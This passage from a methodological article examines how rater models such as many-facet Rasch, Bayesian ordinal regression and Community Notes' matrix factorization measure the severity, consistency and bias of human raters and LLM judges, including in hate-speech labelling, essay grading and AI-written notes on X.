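Most repeated judgments in PRISM were steadier than that, with scores differing by at least 15 points in only 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of those 136 pairs, in which the exchanges were identical, and classified 57% as showing no real preference and 32% as showing a constructed one. They report that content strongly predicted the class, and that every inconsistency about generic content fell into the first. But they had used content to tell the two classes apart, so this result follows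 largely from their definitions.

In *PluriHarms*, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take these results as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise that averages out.

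Raters who give high harm scores may seem more consistent partly because of the scale. Someone who scores nearly every harmful prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. Removing inconsistent raters would then favor people with low thresholds for harm, whether or not their preferences were more genuine. Researchers could test this by comparing raters only on prompts that they scored near the middle.

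Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting by consistency produces better-trained models. A less drastic remedy is to let people say they have no preference. Surveys that add a "don't know" option get very different distributions of answers. A project that offered one could leave out a person's answer about a greeting but keep their judgment of a dangerous request.

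## People and LLM judges placed on one scale

A rater model can treat LLM judges the same way it treats human raters. It can estimate how severe an LLM judge is and where its thresholds between grades lie, and compare both with the estimates for people. The comparison needs a shared scale, and the researcher has to choose whose grades define it.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used human ratings to define the scale. They took 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions range from mild ones, such as whether the comment is disrespectful, to whether it dehumanizes a group, calls for violence or calls for mass killing. One is simply whether the comment is hate speech. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, then answered the same questions about some of the same comments.

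### Anchoring the models to human ratings

Sachdeva and Boudol use the many-facet Rasch model to measure a comment's hatefulness instead of a summary's quality. They first fit it to the human ratings alone, which gives every comment a score and every question a difficulty. They then anchor (hold fixed) these values and use the language models' answers to estimate only the models' severity and thresholds.

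Suppose a comment's score equals the difficulty of a yes-or-no question, so a person with a severity of 0 says yes half the time. If a language model says yes to 70% of such comments, its log-odds are $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, and its severity is −0.85. In a joint fit of people and models, those extra yeses would also raise the comments' scores, which anchoring prevents.

A more severe rater on this scale is less likely to report hate. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with values from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For a rater at −1.27, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers are 3.6 times those for a rater at 0. In a wider test of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), and so closer to people.

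A model's severity also depends on how the researcher asks the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, most models became less likely to report hate, although the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. Asking one question at a time changed MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03.

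Anchoring treats the human scores as correct. All nine models reported hate against Muslims more readily than the human scores predicted, and most reported hate against gay people less readily. The models or the people who set the scores may be biased, but the anchored fit attributes the whole gap to the models.

### A scale built by the models alone

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the nine models' answers about 5,990 comments without anchoring. The resulting scale ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

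The two scales differ most on the severe questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. These questions lie much further apart on the models' scale, and a comment generally has to be more hateful for the models to answer yes than for people to. But the models answer yes more readily than people do when asked directly whether a comment is hate speech. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of each group agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only one of the nine models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally, and that safety training makes them label almost any negative remark about a group as hate speech.

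Wider spacing can also be an artifact, because the unit of a Rasch scale depends on how noisy the raters are. When a panel agrees more closely, every distance on its scale gets larger. The models did agree more closely than people did on most questions, but the milder questions had similar spacing on both scales, so closer agreement can't fully explain the wider spacing.

A rank correlation of 0.916 across comments that range from supportive to genocidal is therefore weak evidence about any particular decision. A moderator who removes only calls for violence needs the models and people to agree about comments close to that threshold.

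### Disordered thresholds

Analysts call a Rasch model's thresholds disordered when they come out in reverse order, which can happen when raters rarely use a middle answer. The table shows two imaginary raters who answer no, unsure or yes when asked whether a comment calls for violence.

| Comment's score minus the question's difficulty | Thresholds at −1 and 1: no, unsure, yes | Thresholds at 1 and −1: no, unsure, yes |
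|---|---|---|
| −2 | 72%, 27%, 1% | 94%, 5%, 2% |
| 0 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 42%, 16%, 42% |
| 2 | 1%, 27%, 72% | 2%, 5%, 94% |

For the second rater, "unsure" is never the most likely answer. The three-answer question works almost like a yes-or-no question, and the analyst could merge "unsure" with one of its neighbors without losing much information.

The nine models' thresholds were in order for four of the questions, including the respect question. The thresholds followed no overall order for dehumanization, violence and genocide, which had five possible answers each. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.758 on a smaller set of 70 comments. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that agreement alone can't show that a rating scale works.

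The table shows why the two findings are compatible. On the comment at −2, two raters of the first kind agree 59% of the time, and two of the second kind agree 88% of the time. Skipping the middle answers raises agreement when most comments are clear cases.

Sachdeva and Boudol explain the ordering by saying that "strongly agree" should have a higher bar than "agree". Disorder is less serious than that suggests, because the second rater's average answer in the table still rises steadily with the comment's hatefulness. Human raters have the same problem. The people who built the collection had already merged the five answers about genocide into two because human raters' thresholds were poorly calibrated. A comment either calls for mass killing or it doesn't, so it's hard to see what "neither agree nor disagree" would mean.

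### Infit and outfit

The usual measure of misfit comes in two versions, called outfit and infit. Let $x$ be a rater's actual grade for an item, $E$ the grade the model expects on average, and $V$ the variance the model expects around it. *Misfit diagnosis*, a page of the Winsteps manual, gives the formulas. Over $N$ grades,

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum\frac{(x-E)^2}{V}, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-E)^2}{\sum V}.$$

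Both should be close to 1. Outfit reacts strongly to a surprising grade on an item that should have been easy to grade, while infit gives more weight to items where the model was unsure. Suppose a rater grades four summaries from 1 to 3:

| Summary | Expected grade | Expected variance | Actual grade | Squared gap | Squared gap ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
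| 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.81 | 8.1 |

Outfit is $10.1/4 = 2.5$, and infit is $1.81/1.60 = 1.1$. Nearly all of the high outfit comes from the fourth summary, which the rater did not grade 3 even though the model predicted a 3 with near certainty. A single unexpected grade may be a typing error, so the analyst should check it before doubting the rater.

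*What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* (Linacre, 2002) treats mean-square values from 0.5 to 1.5 as productive for measurement and values above 2 as damaging. Values below 0.5 mean the grades are more predictable than the model implies, which can make reliability look better than it is. These limits are conventions. *Reasonable mean-square fit values* (Wright and Linacre, 1994) suggests 0.4 to 1.2 for judged performances, and *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* finds no sign that the 0.5 to 1.5 range is based on simulations.

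Neither statistic detects severity. The model estimates a rater's severity first, then measures the differences between the actual and predicted ratings, so a judge who is always harsh by the same amount can have perfect fit.

### Two panels that grade the same summaries

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* applied these statistics to eight people and 17 small open models that had graded 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the people's grades and another to the language models' grades. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.372.

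The models scored higher than the people on the usual measure of reliability, at 0.948 against 0.859. That measure shows how well a panel's grades separate good summaries from bad ones, and it rises with the number of raters. By the standard formula, 17 people like these eight would reach about 0.93, so most of the models' advantage comes from the size of their panel. Correcting for unreliability raises the low correlation between the panels only from 0.372 to about 0.41, so each panel was reliably measuring something that the other measured only in part.

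The choice of people mattered more than the choice of models. Keeping only the seven largest models raised the rank correlation with all eight people from 0.371 to 0.408. Comparing those seven models with only the three experts on the human panel raised it to 0.688. The other five people were crowdworkers, and because the Rasch model gives every rater equal influence, they had more combined influence than the experts.

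The researchers also measured how hard each summary was to grade, using the average gap between actual and predicted grades. People and models had trouble with mostly different summaries. Across all pairs of summary and criterion, the correlation between the two panels' gaps was 0.145. The models' gaps were largest when they judged whether a summary was faithful to its article, while people's were largest when they judged whether it was coherent.

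To see whether erratic raters were responsible, the researchers excluded every rater with an infit or outfit outside 0.5 to 1.5. The correlation between the gaps fell from 0.145 to 0.108, or from 0.283 to 0.222 when the gaps were averaged over each summary's four criteria. The correlation between the quality estimates stayed at 0.372 because the researchers kept the original estimates and removed the flagged raters only from the averages of the gaps. Linacre recommends deleting the suspect grades and checking how the estimates change, which would have required fitting the models again.

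### Severity and version changes in essay grading

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested LLM judges whose severity varied far more. The audit set its hypotheses and tests before collecting any data. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Here are four of them:

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores | Typical error |
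|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart, while all twelve correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone who chose by correlation would pick Opus 4.6, although Llama 4 Maverick's scores were closer to the human ones. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their graders, so the zero point is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the 219-point spread. On a second set of essays, in English, the judges' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

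In both studies, most of the models rated the text more negatively than people did. Eleven of the twelve judges gave the Brazilian essays lower grades than the human reference, and the models that rated hate speech gave comments higher scores than people did. Those higher scores count as less severe, but a high score is good for an essay and bad for a comment.

A new version of an LLM judge can be much harsher or more lenient than the one it replaces. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. All five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain. A school that switched versions between two terms could mistake the shift for a change in its students' writing. Sunkavalli finds that grading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually be enough to detect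 each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

The judges were so consistent with themselves that one or two calls per essay gave a stable score. More calls didn't bring that score closer to the human one because, in Sunkavalli's words, replication "sharpens a biased estimate". Subtracting each judge's average error on 100 human-scored essays helped more, cutting the typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about particular essays, which no adjustment for severity can remove.

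That remaining disagreement matters when a score decides whether an essay passes. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the adjustment, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

### Models that include people and LLM judges

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for estimating these differences while comparing the systems under test. The method is a Bayesian regression for ordered grades. It places each grade on a latent scale and adds up separate effects for the system that wrote the answer and the rater who graded it. It treats people and LLM judges as two groups and pulls each rater's severity towards their group's average. The difference between the two averages estimates how much harsher one group is than the other.

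The regression can also show whether low agreement comes from differences in severity. In one example, the raters' alpha was below zero. Dubois and colleagues subtracted each rater's estimated severity, simulated the grades again, and got a much higher alpha. All their examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how real judges behave. The regression uses the same threshold spacing and noise level for every rater, so it can represent a harsh judge but not a cautious or erratic one.

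Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, go beyond severity. Their model, Bridge, gives people and the LLM judge separate thresholds and connects their latent scores by

$$z^{\text{judge}} = \beta z^{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

$\beta$ is how strongly the judge responds to what people value. Each $x$ is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and the matching $\gamma$ is how much more or less the judge likes that feature than people do. To fit the model, the researchers estimate how likely the judge is to give each grade, either from the judge's output probabilities or by asking it 50 times. They convert those probabilities into a position on the latent scale, then find the thresholds, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best predict the human grades.

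With 20 to 320 human grades, the adjusted judges predicted people's verdicts better than the raw ones, even without any of the features. A plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also helped, but Bridge clearly beat it on one of the two data sets.

Adding the features showed that all six judges scored long answers lower than people did, on both data sets. This contradicts earlier reports that LLM judges favor length. Maia Polo and colleagues think the difference arises because they compared individual answers instead of whole systems. On votes from Chatbot Arena, all six judges also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging answers.

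### How consistent judges can take over a pool

If several LLM judges share a preference that people lack, a model that weights raters by consistency can treat that preference as quality. Suppose three people and nine LLM judges score a set of answers whose true quality has a variance of 1. Each person's score is the true quality plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Each judge's independent noise has a variance of only 0.09, but all nine judges also share an error with a variance of 1, perhaps from a dislike of long answers.

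The nine judges agree closely, so the model's estimate of quality ends up near their consensus. A judge's errors relative to that consensus have a variance of about 0.09, which gives the judge a weight of 11. A person's scores differ from the consensus by the person's own noise plus the judges' shared error. These differences have a variance of 2, which gives the person a weight of 0.5. Together, the three people get about 1.5% of the total weight.

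| How the project combines the scores | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Average of the three people | 0.87 |
| Average of all twelve raters | 0.79 |
| All twelve, weighted by closeness to the consensus | 0.71 |
| All twelve, weighted with the shared error known | 0.89 |

The weighting meant to protect the project from bad raters gives the worst result, and the people appear to be the bad raters. Estimating each rater's severity and thresholds wouldn't help, because the shared error raises the scores of some answers and lowers the scores of others.

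One biased judge among many people would do less harm, since it would disagree with the consensus and get less weight. The risk is greater when models outnumber people, or when a project counts repeated calls to one model as separate raters. Scores a judge gives in a single reply aren't independent either. In Sunkavalli's audit, each reply scored an essay on five criteria, and infit values ran from 0.11 to 0.78, which suggests that the five scores partly reflected one general impression. Asking about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the overlap.

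The hate speech ratings show that this can happen with real judges. On the plain question about hate speech, the nine models had an alpha of 0.861 among themselves, compared with 0.662 for people. But the models agreed less with the typical human answer on this question than on any of the other nine, with a weighted kappa of 0.700. A pool that weighted judges by their agreement with one another would have given the models the most weight on the question where they differed most from people.

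Anchoring keeps the judges from outweighing the people, because the judges' grades can't change the scores of items that people have already rated. For new items, a project needs people to grade a sample, since it can't detect an error that all the judges share from their grades alone. In the example, such a sample would show that the average of the nine judges has an error variance of 1.01, about the same as one person's. Counting the whole panel as roughly one extra person gives the correlation of 0.89 in the last row, slightly better than the people's ratings alone. The project would have to repeat the check whenever a judge's version changed.

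## Community Notes: three-point ratings of notes by people and AI

Human raters, like LLM judges, can share a preference, and on political questions they often form two camps that each rate their own side generously. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, uses a rater model designed to cancel out that bias. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI systems have written some of the notes since September 2025, but only people rate them.

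*Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the program's original name, introduced the scoring model. X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can check the verdicts. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the code and matched X's verdict on 99.7% of notes.

### The scoring model

The model codes the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, as Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out:

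$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n.$$

- $\mu$ is the general mean, which is the same for every rating.
- $h_u$ is the rater's intercept, or leniency. It is positive for someone who finds most notes helpful.
- $i_n$ is the note's intercept, meaning how helpful raters find the note after allowing for their leniency and viewpoints.
- $f_u$ and $g_n$ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way.

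The model estimates the viewpoint factors from the pattern of who agrees with whom, without data on anyone's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the raters' factors closely follow the division between left and right.

The fitting program minimizes the squared gaps between actual and predicted ratings, plus a penalty for large parameter values. The penalty is heavier on intercepts than on viewpoint factors, so when viewpoint and quality could both explain a set of ratings, the model attributes most of the effect to viewpoint.

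Under X's core rules, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the note's viewpoint factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5. A note with an intercept below −0.05 counts as not helpful, and the rest stay at "needs more ratings". X has added other rules. In March 2025, for example, Community Notes began marking a note not helpful if a substantial share of raters on each side of the viewpoint scale had rated it not helpful.

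### Forty ratings from one side, ten from both

Suppose the general mean is 0.2, all raters have a leniency of 0, and their viewpoint factors are 1 (side A) or −1 (side B). A helpful rating is then 0.8 above the mean, and this difference has to come from the note's two numbers, $i_n$ and $g_n$. Together they contribute $i_n + g_n$ for a rater from side A and $i_n - g_n$ for a rater from side B.

If only side A rates the note, the ratings determine the sum of the two numbers but not how to divide it. The penalties settle the division. With a penalty of 1 on the squared intercept and 0.2 on the squared viewpoint factor, three notes come out like this:

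| Ratings | Average rating | Note's intercept | Note's viewpoint factor | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from A, all helpful | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.66 | No |
| 40 from A, all helpful; 5 from B, all not helpful | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.51 | No |
| 5 from A, all helpful; 5 from B: 3 helpful, 1 somewhat, 1 not | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.15 | Yes |

The third note has the fewest ratings and the lowest average, yet it is the only one X would publish. The first note's intercept would stay at 0.13 even with ten times as many ratings from side A. That note may be excellent, but nobody can tell from these ratings, because no one from side B has rated it.

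The model cancels only disagreement that its single viewpoint scale can represent. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refitted the model to data from June 2026 with two viewpoint factors per rater and note, and found that the intercept still separated published notes from rejected ones. This is unsurprising because X had used a similar intercept to select the published notes.

### Notes with few ratings

The penalty also makes the model cautious about notes that few people have rated. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, show that once the other values are fixed, the note's intercept is

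$$\hat i_n = \frac{\sum_u (r_{un} - \mu - h_u - f_u g_n)}{N_n + \lambda},$$

where $N_n$ is the number of ratings and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Suppose the part of each rating left after subtracting the mean, leniency and viewpoint averages 0.45, and $\lambda$ is 1. With five ratings the intercept is 0.375, and X doesn't publish the note. With ten it is 0.41, and X does.

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be published and about five to be marked not helpful, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings.

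A second safeguard is a logistic regression that predicts whether a note about to be published will later lose its helpful status. Its inputs include how ratings divide by viewpoint, whether they arrived in a burst, and how people rated other notes on the same post. Under Community Notes' March 2025 rules, every note waits at least 30 minutes, and one the regression flags can wait up to 180 minutes while more ratings come in. The regression can only delay a note, and it may delay as many as 60% of the notes that turn out to deserve publication.

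None of this gives readers a probability like the "80% confident" in the worked example. "Needs more ratings" can mean that a good note has had few readers, that both sides find the note mediocre, or that they disagree about it. A project using this method to grade AI outputs would want to report those cases separately.

### What the model leaves out

This model is simpler than the threshold models. It gives each rater a single shift, like the simplest models tested on V-Dem's experts, and has no separate noise value for each rater. It also treats the step from "not helpful" to "somewhat helpful" as equal to the step from "somewhat helpful" to "helpful".

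That last assumption can determine whether X publishes a note. If five raters from each side in the example all choose "somewhat helpful", the intercept is 0.27 and X does not publish the note. If the middle answer counted as 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the general mean unchanged, the intercept would be 0.45 and X would publish the note.

Even the single shift can be hard to estimate when raters have few notes in common. Truong and colleagues ran the public code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they had set. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the code left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With a realistic pattern of which raters rated which notes, it left more than 40% unpublished in every condition tested, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. The two simulations also differed in other ways, but the sparse ratings probably explain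 much of the gap.

### The filter on raters' records

Community Notes scores the notes once with everyone's ratings, checks each rater's record against the results, and then scores the notes again without the raters who did badly. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, as it stood in September 2024, gives the rater's score as

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of the rater's valid ratings, and $s$ is how many of them matched the note's final verdict. The penalty term $h$ is the number of notes that the rater called helpful although other raters overwhelmingly tagged them as harassment or abuse. The minimum score to pass is 0.66. A rater who matched the verdict on 24 of 30 notes scores 0.80 and passes, but a single helpful rating for an abusive note would lower the score to 0.47.

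A rating is valid only if the user made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a verdict, so nobody can build up a record by copying known results. Raters also need at least ten ratings in total, and those who write notes must have a good enough record as writers.

Goyal and colleagues point out that everyone who passes the filter has equal influence on a note's intercept. A rater with a score of 0.67 counts fully, while one with 0.65 doesn't count at all. The threshold models instead give raters less weight the more erratic they are.

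### Credibility from agreement

The filter is circular because it scores raters against verdicts that their own ratings helped produce. Suppose someone matches the verdict on 95% of ordinary notes but always disagrees with it on one subject, which accounts for a third of the notes they rate. Their score is about 0.63, so the filter discards all their ratings, including the good ones on ordinary notes. Minority views pose the same problem for safety ratings.

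Counting only notes with a verdict towards the score reduces the circularity. A note that splits the two sides rarely gets a verdict, so ordinary partisan disagreement does little to lower a rater's score. The filter mainly penalizes people who disagree with both sides. Most of them may be careless, but some may be right about a note that both sides misjudged.

Truong and colleagues tested the filter by adding simulated raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. The filter removed most of these raters while they were rare. Once they made up somewhat more than a tenth of all raters, they could change the verdicts. Their ratings then matched the verdicts, so the filter stopped removing them, and no helpful notes got published.

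Real raters may also adapt to being judged by agreement. In September 2022 the program introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a user's rating matches the verdict and falls when it doesn't. New users must reach a minimum score before they may write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after October 1, 2022:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
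| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating (1,202 users active in both periods) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret these findings as evidence that people began to match their ratings to the verdict they expected. In their theoretical model, each rating is a weighted average of the user's own view and the expected verdict, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove the resulting bias from the notes' scores.

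The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The program relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, and it also made notes visible to all US users in October 2022, which could have changed who took part and how. To allow for newcomers, the researchers compared established users with people who joined after the change, and found that the established users' viewpoint factors shifted more. But the model's prediction errors roughly doubled over the same period, which alone could weaken the correlation in the table. The researchers call the comparison of topics descriptive.

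### Other ways to weight raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting each rater by one over the variance of the model's errors in predicting that rater's ratings. A rater whose disagreements follow from their viewpoint would keep full influence, because the model predicts those disagreements. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting cut the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

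They describe this as rewarding consistency instead of agreement, but each prediction includes the note's intercept, which comes from everyone's ratings, so a rater who disagrees with both sides about a note's quality would still be given less weight.

Goyal and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that predictable raters need not be informative. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for the notes' intercepts and 0.3 for an honest rater's noise. A user who follows their own side perfectly and ignores quality has an error variance of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the honest rater, and so would get more than twice the honest rater's weight.

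Goyal and colleagues' model replaces $i_n$ with $\rho_u i_n$, where $\rho_u$ is how strongly the user's ratings respond to quality. The partisan's $\rho_u$ would be zero, so their ratings would not influence the notes' intercepts. Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the current model. Accuracy here means closeness to the estimate from all the ratings, because nobody knows the notes' true quality. As with the anaesthetists, if raters shared a mistake, the model would still treat it as quality.

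### How people rate notes written by AI

Li and Bakker, who are independent of X, built an AI note writer and ran it on the site from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published as helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Marked not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
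| Average intercept, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Rated higher when one person rated both | 15.8% | 13.2% |

X published fewer of the AI notes, but those notes were at a disadvantage. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers the intercept. The last two rows are fairer comparisons, and both slightly favor the AI, though 71% of the pairs in the last row were ties.

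On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but in the version of their analysis that uses the exact viewpoint factor, people far enough to the right scored AI notes lower than human ones. A model that requires agreement between the sides would attribute part of this uneven advantage to viewpoint, which may be one reason the gain in the intercept is so small.

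Raters can also tag the reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). But they more often said AI notes weren't needed (37% against 26%), often because the note had corrected a joke or an opinion. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026), which studied seven months of data, found the same main complaint. X labels AI notes, so some of these ratings may reflect attitudes to AI as well as the text.

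By June 2026, a single AI system, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones. Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI and run the system, report that its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings its notes received, 29% went to notes that X published, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program.

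These figures don't show that the AI writes better notes than people do, because the Community Writer picks posts on which a note is likely to succeed, discards weak drafts, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. People also remain important for coverage, since 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI note.

The Community Writer's developers trained parts of it on past ratings and verdicts, so it learns to write whatever raters on both sides tend to approve. If both sides trust a confident tone or a familiar news source too readily, the AI will learn to use it, and high ratings won't reveal the problem, so someone has to check the notes' accuracy separately. Allen and colleagues did this in 2024 for notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, but AI systems weren't writing notes yet.
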